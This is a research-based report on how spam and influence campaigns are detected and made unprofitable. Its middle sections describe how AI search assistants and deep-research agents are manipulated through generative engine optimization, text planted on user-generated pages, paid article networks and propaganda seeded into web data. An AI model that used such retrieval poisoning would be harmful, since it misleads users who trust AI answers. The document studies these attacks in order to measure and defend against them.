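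Google has published more numbers for a related system, S-CTS, which removes groups of connected accounts that post synthetic spam. It uses both evidence that the accounts are connected and a language model's assessment of their content. In *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, Mathur, Liu and colleagues set a high threshold for automatic action to protect people who use AI tools honestly, and sent doubtful cases to human reviewers. At that threshold, the content model had a precision of 95% for both stories read by synthetic voices and sexual material. It caught 83% of the violations among the stories, but only 68% among the sexual material.

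The content model gets one automatic verdict in 20 wrong, so closing accounts on its verdicts alone would be risky. Also requiring evidence of coordination should spare most people who are experimenting on their own. Liu, Tan and Liu (2026), in an abstract with the same title, report that the whole system had a false positive rate below 0.05% in a test on 16,250 candidate channels a week. If nearly all of those channels were legitimate, the system would wrongly flag at most about eight a week.

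Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) report in another version of the abstract that the system closed 50,000 groups containing 130,000 channels in six months. The groups averaged 2.6 channels, so most must have been small, and coordination is harder to establish with so few channels. Two legitimate channels run from the same office might also share a network and a publishing schedule, and the system could mistake them for a coordinated group and close both.

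The method works better against influence campaigns than testing whether AI made the content, because an operator who rewrites every message may still control all the accounts from the same few machines. But the operator can evade it by using separate devices and staggering the posts, and only the platform can see the evidence. An outside researcher can see that 40 channels tell a similar story, but not that somebody uploaded all 40 videos from one computer.

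## Manipulating the answers of AI search systems

An AI assistant with web search, such as ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews or Baidu's Wenxin, reads search results and writes a single reply. Spammers used to need the user's click, but now they can try to influence what the assistant reads. Marketers call shaping web content so that AI search systems retrieve, cite or repeat it generative engine optimization (GEO). It can be as harmless as adding accurate statistics to a product page.

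### How an assistant builds its answer

*Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an assistant answers a question such as which office chair is best. A fast search, often by keyword, first finds a manageable set of candidate pages. The system then ranks these more carefully by how well they match the question and passes the top few to a language model, which writes a reply based on those pages and lists some of them as references.

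A manipulator's text has to get into that small set and then change what the model writes. Most academic experiments have tested only the second step, by giving the model the manipulated text directly. Firms that sell GEO have to do both. According to Wen and colleagues, these firms write many versions of a text, post them on outside platforms as well as the client's own site, and repeatedly query live assistants to see whether the client appears in the answers. Spammers similarly tested their mail by sending it to their own accounts.

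The text doesn't have to persuade anyone to click. The operator can also post it on a forum or publishing platform that the assistant already uses, and so doesn't need the aged domains and links that made private blog networks expensive. Search engines label paid results as advertisements, but a user reading an assistant's reply can't see that a company paid for an article the reply draws on.

An AI search system's answer can depend on just a few pages. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) examines agents that run many searches and write a long report with sources. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, 17% to 23% of the pages that three open systems retrieved came from sites where users post the content, such as Reddit. The systems repeatedly retrieved the same few pages for different questions on a topic. In a simulation that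 left the live web unchanged, the researchers added a short promotional text to one such page. When the search returned the altered text, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the name it promoted.

Simple filters did not reliably detect the planted text. Excluding all user-posted pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse. After press coverage of the research, moderators of a forum on medical supplements realised that their forum was a target and changed their practices.

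### From two ordered articles to 3,755 accounts

In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a real commercial operation on three Chinese publishing platforms, Bilibili, Baijiahao and 360kuai. They invented a company and paid a GEO vendor for two articles promoting it. One account on Bilibili and one on 360kuai published the articles. They started from these accounts because these were the only articles they knew for certain were advertising.

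A paid article has to name its client, so the researchers collected the accounts' other articles and had a language model pick out likely client names from the titles. They kept names that were specific and rare in ordinary writing, then searched the platforms for other accounts that used them. An account counted as part of the network if it had been active since the start of 2025 and showed at least one sign of coordination, such as writing about several clients, sharing a title about a client with another account, or posting about a client within a day of at least two others. The researchers then looked for more client names in the new accounts and repeated the process until their searches found few new accounts.

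On Bilibili they found 8,525 accounts, of which 2,397 met the test. The total for the three platforms was 3,755. The researchers collected articles from 2,016 of these accounts, excluded 31 genuine news outlets, and classified 466,357 articles from the other 1,985 as paid placements. Only 11% of the placements name an identified client in the title. For the rest, they relied on the form of the title, a text classifier or the account's history. A person who checked 153 articles agreed with 89% of the labels.

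The test for membership had a precision of 92.3% in a hand-checked sample of 72 Bilibili accounts, but this makes it look more reliable than it is. The checker judged that 65 of the 72 belonged to the network, so accepting every account would have given a precision of 90.3%. The test wrongly accepted five of the seven ordinary accounts. Seven is too few to estimate a false positive rate, but some of the 3,755 accounts are probably innocent. The search also missed accounts whose titles contained none of the names the researchers had searched for.

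### Ordinary articles with suspicious timing

On its own, each placement looked like an ordinary article. A typical one had a question as its title, such as which brand of liver tablets was best, and ranked several brands with the client at the top. About 96% of the placements for lesser-known clients promoted ordinary goods and services, such as cosmetics, health products and exam courses, whereas earlier studies of Chinese search spam had found mostly gambling, counterfeit goods and other illicit trade.

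Many of the accounts had names that sounded like news outlets, and they mixed paid articles with reposted news. They had hardly any readers. The median account on Bilibili had nine followers. One account with three followers had published 915 articles for 44 clients, and an assistant still cited it in an answer about private hospitals.

The coordination was visible only when accounts were compared. One title pattern, a "top ten" of anti-wrinkle products, appeared 751 times on 215 accounts. For the median lesser-known client on Bilibili, another account posted about the same client in 61.5% of an account's active weeks, compared with 29.4% if the timing had been random. When paired accounts published the same title on different platforms, the second copy appeared a median of 32 minutes after the first.

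Some of this overlap was bound to appear, because the researchers had used same-day posting to select accounts. When they repeated the timing test without the accounts that qualified only by same-day posting, 101 of 174 clients still showed more overlap than chance would explain. Titles and posting times are public, unlike the device and network records that Google's SAFE system uses, so outsiders can look for the same pattern.

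The coordination continued after the articles changed format. In March 2026, a consumer-rights programme on Chinese state television showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days, and used ranked lists as its example. Such lists fell from 50% of placements on the main Bilibili accounts in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles built around a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. In early September, the campaign for one bicycle brand switched to other formats within days. Many of the new articles, posted by accounts already promoting the brand, called rankings or AI answers misleading and then gave the brand's "real" standing. A filter trained on ranked lists would have missed the new articles, though Tang and colleagues could not tell whether the vendor was evading scrutiny or its clients wanted something different.

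### What the answers show about cause

To see whether the placements reached users, the researchers asked nine assistants about nine product and service categories, usually three times each. They could retrieve 1,580 of the pages the assistants cited. The share of these pages they traced to the network depends on how strict the test is.

| Test | A cited page counts if | All nine assistants | Wenxin | ChatGPT |
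|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | a network account wrote it | 4.5% | 18% | 0% |
| Extended | it passes the strict test, its title closely matches a network article for the same client, or its byline names a network account | 7.2% | 22% | 0% |
| Broad | it passes the extended test, or it names the client | 20% | 38% | 16% |

The strict test misses copies on other sites, while the broad test includes genuine coverage of the client. Baidu's Wenxin cited the network most, mainly through Baijiahao, which Baidu also owns. Most of the other assistants reached the network's articles through copies elsewhere.

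In a second test, eight assistants answered questions about 14 other categories. They named the network's client in 52% of answers and the category's leading brand in 68%. With only 14 questions, the gap could be due to chance.

A rate of 52% is high for lesser-known brands, but it doesn't show that the placements worked, because some clients also had independent coverage. To measure the effect, the researchers would have needed similar brands that had bought no placements, or answers from before and after a campaign. Clients with more placements did not appear in more answers. The category mattered far more. Assistants named the client in at least 79% of answers in five categories and at most 17% in four others. In the first test, assistants named the client in 59% of answers that cited a page naming it, and in 15% of answers that didn't. An already popular brand would produce the same pattern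 without any paid articles.

The television demonstration is better evidence of cause, because a fictitious product has no other coverage. But one demonstration can't show how often the method works. The researchers tested ChatGPT and Gemini using older models, including GPT-4o, so current versions may behave differently.

The assistants did not repeat everything the network published. Wenxin repeated a claim that the bicycle brand was the "king" of its field in two of three runs, but Google's AI Overviews gave that title to an established rival and attributed the brand's claim to commercial promotion. The network had also published articles defending a stock-advice firm, yet 19 of 25 answers about the firm mentioned its regulatory penalty. Assistants seem harder to mislead when an independent record exists, an issue that is also central to the dispute over political manipulation.

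### The Pravda network and gaps in coverage

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in many languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, and the network published more than 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). Riddle reports that the network's sites attract almost no genuine traffic. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded that the network mainly targeted AI systems and called this tactic "LLM grooming".

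NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had promoted. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of cases, according to the AI Incident Database. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues objected in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts and had used obscure ones designed to get round safety filters. They also accused it of mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

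In their own test of four chatbots, only 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all of those citations came in reply to very specific questions that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers therefore blamed "data voids", topics with little reliable information, and found little evidence of successful grooming. Their test was also small, using 13 prompts on a single day.

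The two explanations are partly compatible. An operator who publishes millions of articles will cover many events that nobody else has written about, and can also invent events. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately focused on such topics. One question was whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers about contested or false claims, and both repeated the claim in about 70% of them. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of those answers (about a fifth of all its answers), and Mistral in 48% (about a third of all its answers). When researchers asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, its answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

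The think tank Demos also found that models repeated propaganda more often than Alyukov and colleagues had found. It analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outfit under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, and 52% directly rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Demos described operators placing false material on sites that look reputable so that assistants treat it as reliable.

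These audits all used questions about claims that propagandists were promoting. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, instead used questions that voters might ask. For ten weeks around Latvia's parliamentary election of 3 October 2026, they asked four assistants 54 questions in three languages and collected 18,263 answers. Sources that hostile states owned or influenced appeared in 34.6% of the Russian answers, 9.8% of the English ones and 4.0% of the Latvian ones. The answers were generally factual but rarely identified these sources as linked to a state.

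The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile-state citations. Most went to openly Russian state media and institutions, and the rate did not rise before the election. Hostile-state sources also appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids cannot explain most of these citations. More likely, the assistants tend to cite sources in the language of the question, and Russian state outlets publish a great deal in Russian. A comparison with Sweden's 2026 election supports this explanation, since 20.9% of the Russian-language answers there cited such sources.

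The wording of a question also affects which sources chatbots cite. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages, and almost a fifth of the answers cited Russian state-attributed sources. Questions slanted in Russia's favour produced more of these citations.

The evidence so far suggests that the Pravda network can get false claims into answers where it has little competition, but has had little influence on answers to ordinary questions. None of these audits could compare the answers with those the assistants would have given without the network.

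### Propaganda in training data

The network could also affect what models learn in training, which would be harder to undo. An assistant's operator can block a site from search results at once, but removing something from a trained model may require retraining. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use for training data. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

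A page in the archive does not necessarily end up in a model. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model, the opening sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT, and the model completed the article almost word for word. But it could not reproduce anything from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. The model was too old to have learned from most Pravda articles, so the test could not show whether they affect newer models. DFRLab still expects the archived pages to skew future answers on Russian foreign policy, which is possible but untested.

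Developers can remove such pages before training. TildeOpen's developers, for example, excluded the Pravda network and domains under EU sanctions from their training data.

### Spam rules, self-ranking lists and source checks

PPC Land notes that Google extended its spam policies to AI-written answers in May 2026 without adding new rules. The existing rules leave some room for the kind of operation that Tang and colleagues found. Google's policy on borrowed site reputation does not treat forums and other sites where users post content as violations, although many low-value articles there could still count as scaled content abuse.

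One common tactic seems to have become less effective. Many software companies had published "best of" lists on their own sites and ranked themselves first. Search Engine Land's *Google may be cracking down on self-promotional ‘best of’ listicles* reports that several companies that relied on these lists lost 30% to 50% of their search visibility in January 2026. Ray's *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* then examined Google's AI Overviews for 100 "best" searches on three dates between April and June.

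*Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports Ray's finding that Google's AI Overviews cited lists in which companies rank themselves 38% less often. In 83% of the answers that cited a company's list, Google left that company out of its recommendation. Ray notes that a company's list can therefore help the competitors it mentions. Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* found a 30% monthly decline in citations of self-serving lists, based on more than 2 million citations. Ray and Seer both sell marketing advice, and neither result proves that Google's policy caused the decline.

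A self-ranking list is easy to recognise because the company at the top also owns the site, but the Chinese network published its lists under other names. In October 2026, well after Google changed its policy, AI Overviews still named the network's clients in 59% of answers in the second test.

Fact-checking would not stop much of this either, because a manipulated page can be accurate. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, trained a ranking model to place original pages above versions rewritten to attract citations. They also gave the assistant written guidance on which sources to use. Together these cut the average success rate of seven kinds of attack from 50.32% to 6.20%, while the assistant's use of legitimate sources stayed at 94.12% of its earlier level. But they assumed an attacker who rewrites only one page for each question, whereas a network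 can supply many.

Blocking known sites is simpler, but the claims can remain on other sites. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. Claude agreed with the false claim in a similar number of answers either way (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), but the sample was too small to rule out an effect. According to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026), Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots gave users content even from Russian state outlets under EU sanctions.

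Tang and colleagues recommend treating all pages from one coordinated group as a single source, including copies on other sites. Fifty articles from the group that rank the same bicycle brand first would then count as one opinion. They have not tested this on a live assistant, and it would depend on grouping the accounts correctly. Their own test accepted many ordinary accounts, so an assistant that used it could also discount independent reviewers who happened to write about the same product in the same week.

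## The costs and rewards of running a spam or influence campaign

Most of the defences described so far try to keep a message away from its readers. A defender can also try to make the campaign unprofitable. Paul Graham hoped that filters would lower the response rate until spam stopped paying, but the response rate is only one part of the calculation:

profit = messages sent × (response rate × margin per sale − cost per message)

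The response rate is the share of sent messages that lead to a sale, and the margin is what the spammer keeps from each sale. Filters lower the response rate. Charging postage would raise the cost per message, and closing the seller's bank account would eliminate the margin.

### What 350 million messages earned

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich et al., 2008) measured the response rate by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers. Storm's operators ran a few master servers, which sent instructions through a layer of intermediate machines to the "workers" that mailed the spam. The researchers let Storm infect eight machines they controlled, which then became intermediates. In the instructions passing through these machines, the researchers replaced the spam's link with one to their own copy of the advertised pharmacy. Storm would have sent the mail anyway, and people who clicked reached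 a harmless site that took no card details. The researchers counted a visit to the site's purchase page as an attempted purchase.

| Stage | Pharmacy campaign | Per million messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages Storm tried to send | 347,590,389 | 1,000,000 |
| Messages that mail servers accepted | about 82.7 million | about 238,000 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 30 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.08 |

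The 28 shoppers would have spent $2,731.88 in 26 days, nearly all of it on male-enhancement products. The researchers, whose machines handled only about 1.5% of Storm's workers, scaled this total up and estimated that the whole pharmacy campaign took in about $7,000 a day. A widely quoted expert had credited Storm with "millions and millions of dollars every day". Kanich and colleagues warned against applying their figures to other campaigns because 28 purchases is a small sample.

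These sales come to $7.86 per million messages. A spammer who advertises someone else's pharmacy earns a commission, which the researchers estimated at about half, or $3.93. Hiring someone to send a million messages cost just under $80, so a spammer who paid that price would have lost about $76 per million. Since Storm kept sending pharmacy spam, the researchers suspected that its operators ran the campaign themselves. Their main cost would then have been the wages of a few programmers.

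Large providers were already blocking almost all of this mail. Fewer than 7 in 100,000 of the pharmacy messages sent to the researchers' Gmail accounts reached the inbox, and none reached the inbox at Hotmail. But many smaller mail domains seemed to have no effective filtering. Response rates were highest in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria and lowest in the United States, which the researchers attributed mainly to differences in filtering and in users' education about spam. Spammers could therefore still make money from the least protected users. An influence campaign might similarly succeed in languages that few moderators read.

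### Why better filters can lead to more spam

Suppose a spammer earns $4 for every million messages, close to the Storm figure, and pays $2 to send them. If a new filter blocks half the messages that used to get through, income falls to $2 and profit to zero, so the spammer has no reason to continue.

If sending a million messages costs only $1, the same filter cuts the profit from $3 to $1. To earn as much as before, the spammer has to send three times as many messages. Half of those messages would get through, so people would receive 50% more spam than they did without the filter.

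When a filter improves, a spammer with programmers to pay may need to rent more machines to cover their wages, whereas one with no limit on capacity would already have been sending as much as possible. Spammers can also send each person several versions of a message, hoping one gets through. Kanich and colleagues write that content filters pushed spammers to send more. Sending more has a limit, because repeated mail to the same people probably brings fewer new buyers. About 38% of Storm's pharmacy messages already went to addresses the campaign had targeted before.

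People other than the spammers bear most of the cost of spam. Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Because spam does roughly $100 of harm for every dollar of revenue, it can be worth spending far more to stop a spammer than the spammer earns.

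### Three banks behind most of the sales

A spammer also needs a domain name, a web server, a supplier and a way to take card payments to sell anything. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for which of these would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010, identified the sales programme behind each site, and made more than 100 test purchases.

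A single spam sale could involve many companies. In one example, the Grum botnet sent an advertisement for Viagra. The link led to a domain registered in Russia, with its DNS server in China and its website in Brazil. The payment page was on a machine in Turkey, and the buyer's money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. The order arrived ten days later from Chennai, India.

The researchers' card company told them which bank received the money for 76 of the purchases. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, replica luxury goods and software. This figure assumes that all the sites in one sales programme used the same bank, as nearly all the test purchases suggested.

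One Russian company registered almost 40% of the advertised domains, but a spammer could switch to another registrar and buy a new domain for less than $1. Hijacked computers cost $5 to $10 per thousand in Asia and about $200 per thousand in Western countries. But getting a new account to take card payments took days or weeks, and few banks would knowingly accept spammers as customers. When the researchers kept buying for another four months, they found that many programmes had changed banks, but only one bank was new to the list.

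### Closing the payment accounts

Companies whose products the spammers counterfeited soon began acting on this. A company would buy a fake of its own product and complain to Visa or Mastercard, which traced the seller's bank and threatened it with fines. Stefan Savage, who worked on both payment studies, told Krebs on Security that the process didn't require a judge or a police officer.

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales programmes for two years. Sellers almost always stopped using an account within 30 days of a complaint. The table compares the results of the researchers' next attempt to buy from the same programme after a complaint and after an account went out of use without one.

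| Next attempt to buy | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Payment went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

The last row hardly differs, so complaints mostly forced sellers to move to another bank. Moving was expensive because banks commonly held back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for three to six months. A seller who lost the account could also lose this money, which in many cases was more than $1 million.

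The results also depended on the product. After a complaint, no further purchase succeeded for 38% of the software accounts but only 13% of the drug accounts. Without a complaint, the figure was 18% for both. The software figure covers only 16 accounts, but the sellers' messages support it. In November 2011 one programme told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing, and a participant in an underground forum soon reported that all the counterfeit software programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues think the campaign against counterfeit software succeeded because it pursued every programme and every new account. Complaints about drugs were less consistent, although one advertiser still wrote that "Visa is burning us with napalm".

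Sellers tried to keep test buyers out. Some phoned new customers before taking payment, and others demanded a photo ID or a prescription. After one drug programme began asking for ID, an advertiser said only about 10% of orders were going through. Two programmes that sold software removed the complaining company's products from their sites, because only a brand's owner could file a complaint. Drug sellers also began to disguise their business from the card companies. In 2010 close to 90% of drug payments carried the correct business category, but in the last two months of the study nearly 70% carried a false one. By 2016, rogue payment processors were sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers (McCoy, 2016).

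Padding a message with innocent words costs a spammer almost nothing, but each of these evasions either drove away real customers or made the seller's next account easier to close.

### Disconnecting a host and seizing domains

McColo was a hosting company in California whose customers included the operators of several major botnets. On 11 November 2008, after a *Washington Post* investigation, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off. The hijacked computers in six botnets were still running but could no longer receive instructions.

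After the McColo shutdown, Spamhaus saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60%, while other reports ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thought the low figures probably came from places that counted spam only after blocklists had removed much of it. In *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, Clayton (2009) found evidence for this at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. The provider rejected mail to non-existent addresses for some of these customers, and these rejections fell from as many as 900,000 on some days to about 50,000 a day after the shutdown. Mail rejected by a blocklist also fell by more than spam as a whole. Simple checks had already been stopping much of the spam that disappeared, so many users would have noticed a smaller improvement than the headlines suggested.

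Spam began to rise again after two weeks and returned to its old level in about four months, according to Google figures cited in *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009). Google's researchers thought that spammers were building sturdier botnets, or running them below full capacity to attract less attention.

Seizing domains was even less effective. *Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) studied sellers of counterfeit luxury goods who used hacked sites and other tricks to rank in Google. The profits could be large, since a handbag that cost as little as $20 to make sold for $250. Over two years, two firms acting for the brands seized almost 40,000 domains. But of the 7,484 stores the researchers found in search results over eight months, the firms had seized only 290, or 3.9%.

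The seized stores had typically been running for about two months. Most had a replacement ready, and the sellers redirected their search traffic to it. They did this for 130 of the 214 stores seized by one firm, after an average of seven days, and for 57 of the 76 seized by the other, after an average of 15 days. One campaign redirected its traffic in less than 24 hours. A new domain cost a few dollars, while the legal work to seize it could cost 50 to 100 times as much.

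Removing the sellers' pages from search results looked more promising. To estimate sales, the researchers placed test orders and tracked how quickly the order numbers rose. When one large campaign lost most of its top-100 Google results in December 2013, its orders slowed, and its stores later stopped processing payments. The researchers could not tell whether Google had demoted the pages or the sellers had stopped promoting them. But a seller who loses search traffic has to earn new rankings, which is harder than buying a new domain.

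| Action | What the operators had to replace | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing a store's domain | A name costing a few dollars | 7 or 15 days on average, for stores that redirected their traffic |
| Disconnecting McColo | The control servers of six botnets | About four months |
| Closing payment accounts | A bank willing to take high-risk sales | Days or weeks to get a new account, but counterfeit software programmes closed |

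These times are not directly comparable, because the McColo figure describes spam worldwide while the others describe individual sellers. Still, the effect seems to have depended on how hard the lost resource was to replace and whether the defenders kept going, as the software companies did by complaining about each new account.

### Charging for each message

Another proposal was to charge postage on e-mail. Bill Gates suggested perhaps a penny or less per message, which would hardly matter to someone who sends a few a day. At a penny each, a million messages would cost $10,000, more than 1,000 times what Storm's pharmacy campaign took in per million. Even a hundredth of a penny would have made that campaign unprofitable.

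In a variant of e-mail postage, a stranger would have to put up a small bond, which the recipient could keep if the message was unwelcome. The blog *Internet and e-mail policy and practice* objects that once e-mail costs real money, criminals will find ways to steal it, for example with fake payments from fake banks. Spammers who sent mail from hijacked computers might also have left the computers' owners to pay the postage.

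Proof-of-work requires senders to use computing time instead of paying money. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed it in 1992, and the best-known version is hashcash. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and a number, and runs them through a hash function, which turns any text into an unpredictable string of digits. The computer keeps changing the number until the result starts with enough zeros. Each additional binary zero required doubles the average work, but the recipient can check the answer with a single calculation.

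Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable. If spammers bought their own computers, each machine would have to be limited to about 2,000 messages a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so each puzzle would have to take about 43 seconds.

But spammers were already using other people's machines. If they controlled a million, keeping spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate mail would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, so the puzzle for each message would have to take 346 seconds to solve. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, not counting mailing lists, so it would have spent almost six hours a day solving puzzles.

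Busy senders would have fared worse under the limit of 250 messages a day. Slides by Laurie and Clayton show that 1.56% of the computers in their data exceeded it. Many people also send most of their mail within a few hours and need it to leave immediately, while a spammer's machine can work through the night. In the same data, 13% of the computers exceeded 11 messages an hour, about the rate that the daily limit allows.

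According to CircleID, Dwork agreed that hijacked computers had made the puzzle idea unusable. Camp and Liu later proposed combining the puzzles with a reputation system, since a machine that suddenly starts sending mail is very probably sending spam. This would spare established senders, but the provider would have to know which senders to trust, and a provider that knows this can already filter mail without puzzles.

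### Sponsors who do not need a sale

Some people publish false stories to earn advertising money. The profit formula fits them well if a response is a visit and the margin is what advertisers pay for it. They also depend on an advertising company to pay them. In He and Govindan's survey, for example, 18 machine-written sites shared one advertising account. The advertising company could have cut off all 18 sites' income by closing that account, whether or not their articles were true. As with the banks, this would work only if a new account was hard to get.

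A government or political group that sponsors a campaign does not need to sell anything. It weighs the cost against a benefit it may be unable to measure. In the earlier example, a filter that blocked half the messages ended a spam campaign that cost $2 per million. A sponsor could instead double its budget to get the same number of messages through. At the 2008 price for sending spam, $8,000 would have paid for 100 million messages.

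If senders had to pay postage on each message, a price high enough to put a pill seller out of business might be a minor expense for a foreign ministry. It would be a noticeable expense for a small charity that writes to its supporters.

Sponsors may, however, hire contractors, who want to be paid. Investigators can sometimes find these contractors with a test purchase, as Tang and colleagues did when they ordered two articles. Closing a contractor's bank or advertising accounts could then disrupt its work for several clients. This would not work against a government department that runs its own campaign and has no outside customers.

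### What stays expensive when text is almost free

Spammers could already produce bulk text cheaply in 2008. Infected computers in the Storm botnet filled in templates to generate a different message for every address, and delivering the messages was harder than generating them. Language models make the variations fluent and can adapt them to each reader, but the operator still has to get people to see and believe them.

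In the polling-station example, the operator would need to put more effort into the accounts than into the posts. New accounts are easy to open but look suspicious, while older ones with followers take time or money to acquire. The operator loses that whole investment if the platform closes the accounts, much as high-risk sellers could lose the revenue that banks held back. Closing a connected group of accounts together, as Google does with some video channels, therefore hurts the operator more than removing individual posts.

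The accounts also need an audience. The Pravda network's own sites, for example, had almost none. An operator without an audience has to reach people through search engines, AI assistants, popular commentators or paid advertisements. The companies and commentators involved can refuse to carry the material, and buying an advertisement also leaves a payment record.

Credibility is just as hard to generate, because a model can write in the style of a local newspaper but cannot give a new website a history of accurate reporting. Spammers got around this by buying expired domains or breaking into trusted sites, and influence campaigns can do the same. Extra checks when a domain or a large account changes hands would make a reputation acquired this way less useful, however good the text.

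An AI company can also close the accounts of a customer it catches running a campaign. This is probably more like seizing a domain than closing a bank account, because the operator can open another account, switch to a competitor or run a freely available model on its own machines. The company's main advantage is that it may see the operator's instructions, which can reveal a plan before anything appears in public. It can't see them if the operator runs the model privately.

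### Whether AI makes campaigns more effective

AI makes messages cheaper to produce. Whether it also makes a campaign more effective depends on how many people see the messages and how they respond.

In phishing experiments, messages with personal details drew far more clicks than generic ones, which gives some reason to expect a stronger response. If political messages gained as much from tailoring, a small team could approach each voter with a different argument, which used to require many skilled writers.

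But those experiments did not measure political persuasion. A phishing message succeeds if someone clicks once, whereas a voter may read a false story, doubt it, discuss it with friends and vote as planned. A more persuasive message also has little effect if few people see it. Tripling a message's effect on 1,000 readers achieves only as much as showing the original to 3,000, which would rarely matter in a national election.

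The audits of AI assistants also suggest that volume alone achieves little. Around Latvia's 2026 election, assistants cited openly Russian state media far more often than the Pravda network, despite the network's enormous output. The audits measured only what assistants cited, so they do not rule out effects on social networks or in private chats.

On this evidence, AI probably helps operators most when they already have an audience, as a state broadcaster or a popular commentator does, and least when they have none. Closing fake accounts would not reduce the reach of such a broadcaster or commentator, because their readers chose to follow them.

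## How success was measured

Suppose a social network carries a million posts, and 1% of them, or 10,000, belong to a misinformation campaign. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 9,000 of the campaign's posts and 9,900 of the 990,000 legitimate ones. Its precision is 9,000 out of 18,900, or 48%. If the network removed every flagged post, it would delete more legitimate posts than campaign posts.

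The table repeats the calculation, still for a million items, with other base rates and operating points.

| Base rate | Detection rate | False positive rate | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1% | 60% | 0.1% | 6,000 | 990 | 86% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 80% | 90% | 1% | 720,000 | 2,000 | 99.7% |

If campaign posts are ten times rarer, the same detector's precision drops to 8%. A stricter threshold that cuts the false positive rate to 0.1% raises precision to 86%, even if the detection rate falls to 60%.

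The last row resembles e-mail in 2007, when up to 80% of it was spam. Precision was high, but somebody who received 20 legitimate messages a day would still have lost one every five days, compared with one every 50 days at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Mail providers therefore set their filters to block a message only when it was almost certainly spam, as Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman explain. Ordinary learning methods were designed to minimise the total number of mistakes rather than to meet this requirement. Scott Yih of Microsoft adapted them by training one filter to pick out the difficult messages and a second on those messages alone, which could reduce spam by 20% or more.

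### Why a single score can mislead

Accuracy is the share of items that a detector classifies correctly. The detector in the first row has an accuracy of 98.9%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99%. Cormack and Lynam, in *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*, refused to report accuracy for the filters they tested. They compared a filter's two error rates to a car's safety and fuel consumption. Engineers want to improve both, but adding deaths per kilometre to litres per kilometre would be meaningless.

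Researchers often measure a spam filter by the area under its ROC curve. To draw the curve, they vary the score above which a message is marked as spam and plot the detection rate against the false positive rate at each setting. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen spam message scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, so a perfect filter has an area of 100% and pure guessing gives 50%.

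The area under the ROC curve barely reflects how well a filter works at the settings mail providers use. Those settings have false positive rates between 0 and 0.1%, a range that covers only a thousandth of the horizontal axis. A filter that caught no spam in that range and all spam at higher false positive rates would still have an area of 99.9%.

*The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006) gives results that put the area under the ROC curve at 99.2% for DSPAM, a popular open-source filter. At its own threshold, DSPAM missed 0.99% of the spam and wrongly blocked 1.04% of the legitimate mail. But with the threshold tightened to a false positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 88.8% of the spam. Two other filters in the same tests both had areas of 99.88%, but at that false positive rate one missed 4.5% of the spam and the other missed 22.4%.

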